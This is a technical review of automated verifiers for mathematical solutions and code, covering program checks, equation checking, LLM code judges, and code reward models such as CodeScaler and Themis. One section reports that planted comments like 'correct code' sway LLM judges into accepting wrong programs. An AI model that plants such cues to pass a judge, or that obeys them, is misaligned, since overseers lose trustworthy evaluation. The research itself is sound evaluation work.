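*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested arithmetic on its own by asking Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters whether calculations were correct. Each calculation mixed addition and subtraction and had three to ten three-digit numbers. For each length, the test included 500 correct calculations and 500 wrong ones. Every wrong result was within 5% of the true one, so a rough estimate would not expose it.

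The models reasoned step by step before answering. The 1B model got worse as the calculations grew longer, while the 3B model held steady. When the 1B model wrote a short Python script to compare the two sides, most of the decline disappeared. The script only had to copy the calculation from the prompt, so the test shows the benefit of exact arithmetic without the difficulty of translating prose into code.

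### Does checking a sum require memorisation?

Kang and colleagues blame the 1B model's trouble on a lack of room to memorise arithmetic facts, and they offer a proof that checking without tools requires a great deal of memorisation. The task is to decide whether $a + b = c$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to $M-1$ and $c$ from 0 to $2M-2$. There are about $2M^3$ such cases. Their lemma states that for any learning method that is close to optimal,

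$$I(X; \theta \mid P) = \Omega(M^3)$$

Here $X$ is the set of training examples, $\theta$ the trained model's parameters and $P$ the distribution the examples come from. The left side measures how much information the parameters contain about the particular examples, which grows at least in proportion to $M^3$. With a tool that evaluates $a + b = c$, this amount falls to zero because the parameters no longer need to depend on the examples.

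The lemma can't be right as stated, because addition has a short algorithm. Column addition adds the digits in pairs from right to left and carries when a total exceeds nine, and these rules work for every $M$. A learning method that produced a model with these rules built in, whatever the examples, would make no mistakes, and the model's parameters would contain no information about $X$. The quantity would then be zero even without a tool, by the same argument that Kang and colleagues use for the case with a tool.

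Kang and colleagues' proof ends by describing a model that "directly memorizes" the cases. It therefore shows what it takes to store a table of sums, but not that a verifier needs one. They call the analysis a conceptual illustration in an idealised setting.

The experiment also fits poorly with pure memorisation. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to pick ten three-digit numbers in order, so the 3B model cannot have stored the totals and must have broken the calculation into smaller steps. A simpler explanation for the 1B model is that it makes occasional errors, and a longer calculation gives it more chances to make them. At 97% accuracy per operation, it would complete two operations correctly 94% of the time but nine only 76% of the time. Running code is a sensible remedy under either explanation.

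### Letting a small model write the check

T1 builds a verifier from this idea. It multiplies an ordinary verifier's score $r$ by the result $f$ of a program check, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; f(x, y_i)\, r(x, y_i)$$

For mathematics, the model writes four programs per solution, and the solution passes if at least one of them prints "True". The programs don't have to follow the solution's steps and may instead solve an equation afresh and compare the results. GPT-4o-mini supplied training examples, but in use the small model solves and checks problems by itself, so the gains do not come from a stronger model working alongside it.

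With 64 attempts per problem on MATH500, Llama 3.2 1B reached 45.8% by majority vote and 45.4% with a generative verifier of its own size. Adding the program check to the verifier raised accuracy to 50.6%. Replacing the program check with a second round of written checks gave 46.0%, so extra computation does not explain the gain. The program check alone reached 52.4%, which suggests that the written checks contributed nothing at this size. Combining the program check with a process reward model gave 53.2%.

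Kang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that rejecting more wrong solutions always improves best-of-N if the share of correct solutions accepted stays the same. In their measurements, that share fell from 77.6% to 74.3% when they added the program check to the generative verifier, while precision rose from 62% to 77%. Results still improved overall, with the largest gains in algebra, number theory and counting, but they got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems.

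### Verifiers that calculate while they check

*Generative Verifiers*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced a generative verifier often called GenRM. It has no calculator, so it can repeat the mistake it should find. In one of Kang and colleagues' cases, a small verifier of this type marked a solution step as correct even though the step stated that 37 × 2 is 374. A program caught the error.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, give a harder example, about choosing three numbers from 1 to 100. The solution states that there are 5,884 ways to choose 3 things from 34. A generative verifier wrote the same 5,884 in its own review and accepted the solution. The correct value is

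$$\binom{34}{3} = \frac{34 \times 33 \times 32}{6} = 5984$$

Several successors let the verifier pause its check to use a tool. In *AMTFV* (2026), the verifier requests a calculation, a mathematical toolbox carries it out, and the verifier continues with the result. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a system that checks a solution claim by claim, keeps the tool's output as evidence, and stops at the first claim that fails. The evidence lets a person confirm the rejection quickly, but stopping there leaves any later mistakes unexamined.

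The Agentic Verifier in *AgentV-RL* checks each solution twice. One pass follows the argument from the question to the answer, and the other works backward from the answer to what would have to be true for it to hold. Each pass makes a plan, checks the steps with up to three Python calls, and gives a verdict. The verifier ranks solutions by the average of the two passes' confidence scores. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do this, first on examples of successful checks and then by reinforcement learning.

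They report a gain of 25.2 percentage points on MATH500 over an outcome reward model, but that model did far worse than the untrained Qwen3 model. The next table separates the contributions by showing the share of problems solved when each verifier chose among 128 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Agentic Verifier without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
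| Agentic Verifier with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

With 128 attempts, the total gain over the original model on MATH500 was 6.6 points, of which Python accounted for 1.6. With 64 attempts, Python added only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from the structured checking and the training. These totals cover all kinds of mistake, so Python may matter much more for calculation errors alone, which are not reported separately. On grade-school problems, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 95.4%, compared with 93.3% for the Agentic Verifier.

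A tool also helps only when the verifier uses it. The Agentic Verifier made a median of zero Python calls when its final verdict was wrong and one when it was right. About a tenth of the calls failed because of an error in the code.

### Checking equations as the solver writes them

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) replaces the verifying model with a simple program and a computer algebra system. While the solver is still writing, the program picks out each finished equation and the algebra system evaluates both sides, substituting sample values for any variables. If the two sides disagree, the program deletes everything the solver wrote after the faulty line and adds a note that the line is wrong, giving both values. The solver then continues from there, with at most three corrections per question.

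They tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a small Qwen3 model. Nearly all of the gain came from answers in which the checker had flagged an equation, as expected if the corrections caused it. The 30B model benefited most on problems that it sometimes solved without help. A correction marks a line as false but doesn't show how to fix it.

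The checker checks each equation separately, without using the question. It would flag 4.20 + 9.45 + 1.35 = 15.10, since the total is 15.00, but it would pass Tim's 10 × 0.8 = 8 because the arithmetic is correct. It also misses errors in prose. Depending on the model, it found a false equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers.

The method would make a poor filter for finished solutions. It flagged more than half of the 30B model's answers, although only 38% of that model's uninterrupted answers were wrong. Even if it caught 72% of the wrong answers, it must also have flagged about two in five of the correct ones. In some of these, the solver may have written a false line and then recovered, while in others the equation may hold only under a condition given in the question. A false alarm does little harm when it only prompts the solver to look again, but rejecting every flagged answer would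 discard many correct ones.

### Three ways a translation goes wrong

A program that recomputes a solution can copy its wrong set-up. Toh and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. Phi-3-mini took all 720 arrangements and subtracted the 144 in which the three sit in one block, leaving 576. It should also have subtracted the arrangements where only two of them are neighbours. GPT-4o translated the steps faithfully into a program, so the program also produces 576 and the solution passes. The right answer is 144, because the other four people can sit in 6 ways, and the three can then take separate gaps between them in 24 ways.

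A program can also correct a mistake without reporting it. In another of their examples, the task is to find the minimum of $(x+5)(x+2)/(x+1)$ for positive $x$. Phi-3-mini differentiated wrongly and answered 10. GPT-4o's program differentiated the original function instead, which leads to the correct minimum of 9. The answers differed, so the filter rightly dropped the solution, even though the program had not checked the solution's steps.

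The repair hides a calculation error when the solution's final answer happens to be right. For the earlier solution that says "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples", the program adds 5 and 8, gets 13 and reports a match without flagging the false sum. That matters to a teacher marking the work or a developer labelling each step for training.

Finally, the program can contain a mistake. Kang and colleagues describe a correct solution that their generative verifier accepted and the program rejected. The program simplified two algebraic expressions and tested whether they were identical. They were equal but still written in different forms, so the test failed.

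A safer test subtracts one expression from the other and asks whether the difference simplifies to zero. *AMTFV* does this for a shopping problem in which chocolate bars cost $c$ each and vanilla bars cost 2 more. Jamie's three vanilla bars and one chocolate bar come to $c + 3(c+2)$, and Kevin's five chocolate bars come to $5c$. The solution gives the total as $8c + 6$, and subtracting this from the true cost leaves

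$$c + 3(c+2) + 5c - (8c+6) = c$$

The difference is $c$, not zero, so the proposed total is wrong.

### Choosing a check by cost and kind of error

The costs below come from different models and problems, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Extra cost | Calculation errors | Wrong set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation checks during writing (Elimelech and colleagues) | 22–25 milliseconds of processor time per check, and 6–7% more text from the solver | Catches those written as equations | Misses them |
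| Programs by a 1B model (Kang and colleagues) | 611 tokens per solution | Catches most if the code is sound | Catches some, when the program solves the problem afresh |
| Written checks by a 1B model (Kang and colleagues) | 4,431 tokens per solution | May repeat them | Can catch them, but weakly at this size |
| Agentic Verifier, 4B (Zhang, Fu and colleagues) | 8,349 tokens per solution, against 2,560 for the untrained model | Catches them when it calls Python | Can catch them |

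When a solution is full of explicit equations, it makes sense to evaluate them first, which needs no second model. A failed equation is a good reason to ask the solver to try again. Where only the final number matters and the solver is often wrong, a program check adds little computing to a generative verifier, about 14% by Kang and colleagues' estimate. Added to a process reward model, which writes nothing, it roughly doubles the computing. They found that with only a few attempts per problem, the same amount of computing gave better results without the program check.

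If the solver is right more than about nine times in ten, a solution with a mismatch is about as likely to be right as wrong, so a person or a stronger model should review it. The exact threshold depends on the translator, so the user should measure both acceptance rates on solutions with known answers.

If the likely mistakes are misread questions or missed cases, a faithful translation will reproduce them. The same money is better spent on having a different strong model solve the problem without seeing the solution, or on a verifier that checks the argument against the question. Proofs usually need the verifier, since most of their steps contain no number to recompute.

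## Why different programs get similar scores

Code is harder to judge line by line than a written calculation. A false sum is false whatever the question was, but a line of code can give the right result on almost every input and the wrong one on a few. A program is correct only if it does what the task asks on every allowed input. It can break when one character changes, yet behave the same after a complete rewrite.

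### One comparison sign

Suppose the task is to count how many exam scores are at or above the pass mark. This function is correct:

```python
def count_passes(scores, mark):
    passes = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s >= mark:
            passes += 1
    return passes
```

A second version is the same except that its fourth line reads `if s > mark:`. It leaves out anyone who scored exactly the pass mark, so it is wrong. A third version looks quite different:

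```python
def count_passes(scores, mark):
    return len(scores) - sum(x < mark for x in scores)
```

This program counts the failures and subtracts them from the total, which is also correct. The table traces all three programs on the scores 40, 50 and 60, with a pass mark of 50.

| Score | First version: `s >= 50` | Second version: `s > 50` | Third version: `x < 50` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | no | no | yes |
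| 50 | yes | no | no |
| 60 | yes | yes | no |
| Result | 2 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

If the middle score were 55, all three versions would return 2. Their outputs differ only when a score equals the pass mark. If each score is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, three random scores include a 50 only about 3% of the time. A verifier that works through one typical input would therefore probably find no error. To find the bug, it has to notice that the task says "at or above" but the code's comparison lacks an equals sign.

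A program's textual similarity to a correct program is a weak guide to its quality. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to alter working programs, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes by adding bugs such as off-by-one errors. They tested which programs still worked, and a programmer graded each one by how much repair it needed. Among 1,632 programs worth repairing, textual similarity to a reference solution had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the grade, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The grades also reflect readability, so they don't measure correctness alone.

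### How an average hides a wrong token

Code-Rev, the likelihood-scored verifier that Liang and colleagues built for programs, averages over all the tokens, so each one has only a small effect on the score. Take a program of 120 tokens that contains the comparison above. Say the verifier gives the wrong sign a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.6, and all the other tokens keep the same probabilities. The wrong program's score is then lower by

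$$\frac{\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.4}{120} = \frac{0.405}{120} \approx 0.003$$

Now take a correct program with an unusual style. Twenty of its tokens, such as rare variable names, each have a log-probability 0.5 lower than their ordinary counterparts. This lowers its score by

$$\frac{20 \times 0.5}{120} \approx 0.083$$

The harmless differences change the score about 25 times as much as the bug does. The correct program and its buggy one-character variant get almost the same score, while the unusual correct program scores well below both. Best-of-N selection with this verifier would choose the buggy variant over the unusual program that works.

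These numbers are invented to illustrate what training has to overcome. Training on pairs of right and wrong programs can make a wrong token much less probable. To outweigh the twenty harmless tokens, the verifier would have to give the right sign more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the probability of the wrong one. This is possible at least in mathematics, where Math-Rev gave some planted errors extremely low probabilities. Training can also reduce how much harmless variations lower a program's score, and a real bug may lower the probabilities of the tokens after it, which would widen the gap between right and wrong programs.

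The calculation does not directly apply to other kinds of verifier, such as outcome reward models and prompted models that answer "correct" or "buggy". These don't average over the program's tokens, so one token can in principle change the result completely. If they also miss small bugs, averaging cannot be the reason.

### Programs with a single bug

Prompted models miss many small bugs, though they do better than chance. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) changed each MBPP reference solution in one place, such as by swapping a comparison, shifting a constant by one or dropping a condition. They kept a changed program only if it failed a test that the original passed. Their held-out set has 337 of these buggy programs, each paired with the correct original.

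Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B correctly classified 62% of the buggy programs and 71% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 66.5%. Because each buggy program has a correct partner, the model's within-problem AUC was also about 0.665. So even a small model often classifies two nearly identical programs differently. But it accepted 38% of the buggy programs, so with equal numbers of right and wrong programs, only about 65% of those it accepted would work. Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples raised its accuracy to 66% on buggy programs and 80% on correct ones.

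One task asks for the `n`th term of an arithmetic progression with first term `a` and step `d`. The correct program computes `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the buggy one computes `a + (n - 2) * d`. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the buggy program returns 7. The fine-tuned model's most probable answer was that the buggy program is correct. In three of eight random attempts, it called the program buggy and gave an input that exposed the bug, so it could do the necessary check, but not reliably. The bug shows up on every input where the step isn't zero, so the model did not need to find a rare case.

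The results may not apply to a solver's own mistakes, because these are rarely single changes to a correct program. MBPP has also been public since 2021, so the model may have recognised some of the original solutions.

### Programs that cannot run

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, reports that a much larger model accepted most programs that were not even valid Python. The study repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 421 programming problems. In the original run, Python's parser, which reads a program before it runs, rejected less than 1% of the answers from every version. In the repeat, it rejected 63% and 67% of the answers from the two versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The cause is unknown and could be a fault in the model files or in how the software loaded them. Almost all the errors involved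 closing brackets, as in this line, which has one too many:

```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

For the version with the most errors, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 60.6% of the programs that Python could not parse and 83.4% of those it could. About 59% of the programs it accepted for that version could not run.

Programs that fail to parse may also differ from valid programs in other ways, so Fetanat also ran a controlled test that added one extra bracket to each of 13,404 valid programs from the unaffected version. The judge's acceptance rate fell from 84.1% to 60.2%. These rates give an AUC of about 0.62 for telling a program from its broken copy. When nearly every program had the extra bracket, the judge still approved at least one of 32 attempts on 91.9% of the problems, although none could pass a test.

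This judge had an advantage over an ordinary verifier because its prompt included a correct reference solution, but it had to answer with a single character and no written reasoning. It may have treated the bracket as a typo and judged the method instead, as a teacher marking an exam reasonably might. But the verdict is wrong for anyone who plans to run the program, and Python's parser can find such errors with very little computation.

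### Comments, names and unused code

A verifier's verdict can also change when the program's behaviour stays the same. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected one correct and one wrong program for each of 200 beginner contest problems in five programming languages. They removed all comments and then made edits that do not change what a program does. The table shows the Python results. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs accepted, then the percentage of wrong programs rejected.

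| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 | 49.0 / 83.5 |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 | 83.3 / 58.1 |
| Comment that the author is a beginner | 79.6 / 71.0 | 76.0 / 67.8 | 53.2 / 86.8 | 49.5 / 84.9 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 | 24.5 / 93.0 |
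| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 | 50.0 / 81.9 |
| One unused function added | 77.7 / 67.2 | 81.6 / 56.8 | 60.7 / 80.2 | 44.4 / 82.8 |

The comment "correct code" made every judge accept more programs, both right and wrong. Comments describing the wrong task had the opposite effect. In most cases the rate of accepting right programs and the rate of rejecting wrong ones moved in opposite directions, so balanced accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in 16 of the 20 comparisons. So if every candidate carried the same comment, the judge would usually separate right from wrong about as well as before, but would accept more or fewer programs overall.

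Comments distort the comparison more when they differ between candidates. Llama accepted 42% of the wrong programs labelled "correct code" but only 25% of the correct programs whose comments described the wrong task. For GPT-4o judging JavaScript, the rates were 56% and 58%, so its verdicts hardly separated the two groups. These are extreme combinations, and a reviewer might reasonably object to a false comment. But one solver's attempts often have different comments, and best-of-N favors whichever wrong attempt looks most convincing.

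Adding more unused code had a larger effect. With eight unused functions, Gemini accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, but rejected only 47% of the wrong ones, down from 64%. Longer random names also made it more lenient, which is odd because they make a program harder for a person to read.

Misleading names can cause a model to misidentify what a program does. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in Python functions with neutral placeholders, such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated function. One of their tests, which asks whether a short description matches a function, resembles a verifier's task. Models generally performed worse with less informative names and worse still with misleading ones, and their answers often followed the false names. Neither changes to the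 prompt nor fine-tuning removed the effect. It was smaller when a model could find the answer from nearby code alone. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

A model's average accuracy may not show how often its answers change after edits that don't affect what the code does. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models that write statements about how hardware code behaves. Renaming the identifiers raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, but the model got 19.5% of the behaviours it had previously described correctly wrong. Adding only grouping parentheses made 21.8% of one model's correct answers wrong and 27.0% of the other's. These models described code rather than judging it, but a verifier also has to work out what the code does.

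### Different text, same behaviour

Checking a program against a reference solution means deciding whether the two always give the same output. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on this task with 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall.

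| Difference between the programs | Average of 17 models | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Python, variables renamed | 76.4 | 88.2 |
| Python, different algorithm | 67.3 | 84.2 |
| Python, different algorithm and variables renamed | 67.0 | 83.2 |
| Assembly code, rewritten by an optimiser | 65.8 | 84.5 |
| Graphics-chip code, restructured for speed | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| C, with a section removed that may or may not matter | 47.9 | 68.8 |
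| All pairs | 62.8 | 78.0 |

The models handled renaming best and did much worse when the programs' structure changed. On the graphics-chip programs, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the different ones. The second figure is less impressive because the different pairs came from unrelated computations, and a model that called every pair different would score 100% on them.

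o3-mini made the opposite mistake when the text barely changed. It had correctly judged two graphics-chip programs equivalent, one of which contained two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. Deleting either instruction lets some threads read data too early or overwrite it too soon, but the model still called the programs equivalent. After a hint about the missing instructions, it explained both bugs correctly. This is a single case, but it resembles the counting example, in which a small deletion breaks the program and a large rewrite does not.

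### Abstract code, simulated execution or surface cues

Liang and colleagues blame the abstract nature of code, mainly because written descriptions helped Code-Rev. But a description could help for another reason, which is that it can spell out an error in more words. If the solver misunderstood the task as counting scores above the pass mark, the description would probably include several words showing that mistake, where the code differed by only one character. Those extra words would also carry more weight in a likelihood-scored verifier's average. If the solver understood the task and merely typed the wrong sign, the description might hide the bug by stating what the program should do.

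The evidence on names also gives only limited support to the idea that models struggle mainly because code contains too little ordinary language. If that were so, removing meaningful names should greatly lower their accuracy. In Moon and colleagues' Python test, random names lowered balanced accuracy by at most 3.6 points, although the judges were already wrong on more than a quarter of the unedited programs. In *EquiBench*, renaming the variables in pairs of programs with different algorithms lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Shen and colleagues did find a general decline when names became uninformative, so words in the code do help. The other two studies used contest programs, which may have had few informative names to lose.

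Another explanation is that a verifier has to simulate execution, following the values of variables through loops and conditions without running the code. This fits the counting example, where the bug becomes obvious once someone traces the right input, and a result from Wang and colleagues. The verdicts of judges that read the programs once had a correlation of 0.35–0.40 with the truth, roughly what a judge would get by being right 70% of the time on equal numbers of working and broken programs. A system that could run the programs improved the correlation by 17% with one model and 21% with another. It also gathered other information and had several judges discuss the program, so running the code may not account for the whole gain.

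A model asked to think of tests still has to simulate running them. When Moon and colleagues prompted Gemini to write test cases before judging, its average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The comment "correct code" still made it accept about 8 percentage points more of the correct programs and reject about 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Misleading descriptions did have less effect. Bottman and Oblomkov's untuned model also had trouble predicting results, since only 61% of the inputs it offered as evidence of a bug exposed one.

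Difficulty simulating a program can't explain why a judge accepts one with an extra bracket, because that error is visible without tracing. It also doesn't explain why a comment changes the verdict. Reliance on surface cues explains the effect of comments and fits the mistakes on restructured programs. It may also explain part of the bracket result, if the judge responds to the program's overall appearance, which one character hardly changes. But a verifier that relied on overall appearance alone would usually give the same verdict to a program and its single-bug copy, and the 3-billion-parameter model often told them apart. Some of that success could also come from a surface cue, since `n - 2` looks unusual in a formula that normally contains `n - 1`.

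The most likely explanation combines the last two. A model works out some of what the program does and relies on appearance for the rest, so it makes more mistakes when the program is hard to trace or looks misleading. Describing the behaviour as abstract adds little to this explanation unless "abstract" means hard to work out from the text. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may trace programs far better.

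Most of the studies recorded verdicts rather than scores, so they do not show whether the scores themselves are similar. Wang and colleagues did collect scores, on a scale from 0 to 5. Among the repairable programs, the simplest judges' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the true grades and averaged 2.4 and 1.8, compared with a true average of 2.9. The scores therefore gave some information about how the programs ranked but were too low to use without adjustment. The 2024 claim describes only part of the problem, because a verifier can also give very different scores to programs that behave identically.

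A developer can test for both faults by scoring three versions of a working program: the original, a copy with one small bug that makes a test fail, and a rewrite that behaves the same as the original. If the rewrite usually changes the score more than the bug does, best-of-N selection will often pick programs by their style. Deleting comments before scoring removes some misleading cues but also useful explanations. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) compares judges on full responses, on code with comments and on code alone, and developers can run the same comparison on the verifier they use.

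## Training and reasoning that separate right code from wrong

With suitable training, a reward model that reads code without running it gives right and wrong programs clearly different scores on average. Judges that read code and reason at length also pick the right program much more often than judges that do not reason at length. Both kinds of verifier still miss many errors in the work of strong solvers.

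### Learning from a solver's own programs

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an outcome reward model on pairs of programs. Each pair has a correct program $y_w$ and a wrong one $y_l$ for the same problem. The programs came from a reinforcement learning run in which Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter solver, made eight attempts at each programming-contest problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Zhu and colleagues discarded the programs from the first 100 of the 250 training steps and built 52,574 pairs from the rest. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$, which is Math-Rev's loss without the margin $\gamma$.

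The score $r$ comes from a scalar head, unlike in Code-Rev, where it is an average over tokens. In a later analysis, correct programs scored 10.94 on average and wrong ones 3.77. For a pair with exactly these scores, the loss is below 0.001, so training on it would hardly change the model. In one reported failure, the correct program scored 3.97 and the wrong one 7.53. The loss for that pair is 3.59, so training on it would push the model strongly towards reversing the order.

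The AUC was 0.879, so the wrong program outscored the correct one in about one pair in eight. Zhu and colleagues call the pairs randomly sampled, which suggests that the AUC pools programs from different problems, but they do not say whether both programs in a pair had to answer the same problem. A pooled AUC could understate how well the model compares attempts at one problem, because the loss, like Math-Rev's, does not make scores comparable between problems. It could also overstate this if the scores partly reflect how easy a problem is.

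The program that the reward model scored highest in each group of attempts was correct 79.8% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues do not report what share of groups held both right and wrong programs. If 60% of the groups held only correct programs and 10% held only wrong ones, the reward model would reach 79.8% by choosing correctly in just about two thirds of the remaining groups. All these figures come from the problem set that supplied the training pairs, so they may be higher than they would be on new problems.

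Best-of-N results are better evidence, because they depend only on comparisons within a problem. With eight attempts per problem on a set of contest tasks, choosing by CodeScaler's score raised the share solved from 15.9% to 21.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.4% to 25.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Neither model had supplied training pairs for CodeScaler. Much of the improvement came from Skywork-Reward-V2, the general-purpose reward model that Zhu and colleagues started with. Choosing among the same attempts by its score solved 19.7% and 21.8%.

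The extra training mattered more when the scores served as rewards for training a solver. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 38.6% on four benchmarks when trained with rewards from CodeScaler, 29.3% with rewards from Skywork, and 37.0% with rewards from running the tests.

### A short correct program that scored too low

In the failure with scores of 3.97 and 7.53, the task is to find the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that moves every black ball (1) in a row to the right of every white ball (0). For the row 100, the answer is 2. The correct program scans from the left and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls it has already passed, which gives 2. The wrong program does the same from the right and returns 0, because it solves the opposite task of moving the black balls to the left. The wrong program is also more than twice as long as the correct one and has a comment on nearly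 every step.

Zhu and colleagues found that when a wrong program had the top score in its group, it was on average 28% longer than the correct programs that came top in other groups, and the solver had written 38% more reasoning before it. They conclude that the reward model partly relies on length. But in their training set-up the reward model scores only the extracted code, so longer reasoning could not have raised the score directly. The longer reasoning may instead mean that these problems were harder, and hard problems tend to have both longer programs and more errors. Comparing long and short programs for the same problem would separate the two explanations.

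### The same verifiers on other people's tests

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested dozens of reward models, including CodeScaler, on about 4,800 pairs of right and wrong programs in eight languages. Many pairs consist of a buggy program and its corrected version, so the two programs often have similar text. Both programs in a pair answer the same task, so accuracy here measures how well a model tells right from wrong code within a single problem.

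They also had the models rank 40 programs by several solvers for each contest problem. In another test, the models judged pairs that other researchers had altered to mislead a verifier. The table shows accuracy on both kinds of pairs and the rank correlation with test results. The accuracy on altered pairs and the rank correlation are for Python.

| Reward model | Right–wrong pairs (%) | Ranking 40 programs | Misleading pairs (%) |
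|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3 | 0.50 | 83.0 |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8 | 0.44 | 74.5 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4 | 0.44 | 75.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 87.3 | 0.39 | 57.7 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5 | −0.01 | 63.0 |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0 | 0.22 | 53.1 |

An accuracy of 87% on such pairs is strong evidence that reading code does not inevitably produce similar scores for right and wrong programs. CodeScaler's extra training barely improved accuracy on the ordinary pairs, but it improved ranking and greatly increased resistance to misleading changes. AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code, got 82.5% of the pairs right, yet its ranking of 40 programs was unrelated to which ones worked.

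The Themis models lead on the ordinary pairs partly because about half of these pairs come from RunBugRun, a collection of contest submissions that also supplied some of the models' training data.

Paul and colleagues trained on more than 350,000 pairs, covering speed, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness. Their loss adds two terms to the one for CodeScaler:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \lambda \log p(y_w \mid x) + \mu\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

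Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the better and the worse program. The $\lambda$ term preserves the model's ability to write the better program, and the $\mu$ term discourages extreme scores. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign before $\mu$, which would encourage extreme scores, so this is probably a misprint. The $\mu$ term also pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. This limits how far all the scores for one problem can shift together, which should make a single cut-off across problems more workable. Without the two extra terms, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on correctness fell from 91.8% to 89.4%.

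### Strict labels, and programs for the wrong problem

Some developers of reward models count a program as correct if it passes most of its tests. Zhu and colleagues compared their strict rule with one that accepted programs passing more than 70% of their tests. The strict rule did slightly better at choosing among eight attempts, 42.9% against 42.4%. It also produced a higher average score when used to train a solver, but only because of a large difference on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The looser rule did better on two of the three contest benchmarks. Strict labels make sense in principle, but these results support them only weakly.

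Test quality made a clearer difference. Zhu and colleagues built another reward model from problems with tests written by a language model. A solver trained with its scores solved 11.6% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 16.0% for a solver trained with the original model's scores. Weak tests let wrong programs be labelled correct in the training pairs, so the reward model learns to favour some of their faults.

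For about 30% of the data, the team added pairs in which the worse program answered a different problem. On a test that included such programs, the AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.990. A program for the wrong problem is much easier to reject than one with a subtle bug, so the 0.990 is not comparable with the 0.879.

CodeScaler also uses a parser to check syntax, which avoids the failure Fetanat found with extra brackets. When its scores are used as rewards, a program that does not parse gets 0, and every other program gets $\ln(1 + e^r)$, which is always above 0, where $r$ is CodeScaler's score. Adding this check and stricter code extraction to the Skywork model raised the trained solver's result on one contest benchmark from 23.2% to 27.5%. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it to 33.9%.

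### More examples make scores more reliable

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a verifier for software agents, to read an agent's entire attempt at fixing an issue and answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES when only the two answers are possible:

$$r = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

The final training set had about 100,000 attempts by several models, labelled by running tests. With 500 examples, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. A verifier trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse choices when given more attempts, because each extra attempt was another chance for a wrong one to get an extreme score. Gains in best-of-N levelled off at around 25,000 examples, but more data continued to improve calibration and the separation between right and wrong attempts.

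The ratio of right to wrong training examples affected calibration much more than ranking. The table shows results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, with the same total training data in each row.

| Right : wrong | AUC | Calibration error | Issues resolved, best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6 |
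| 1 : 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2 |

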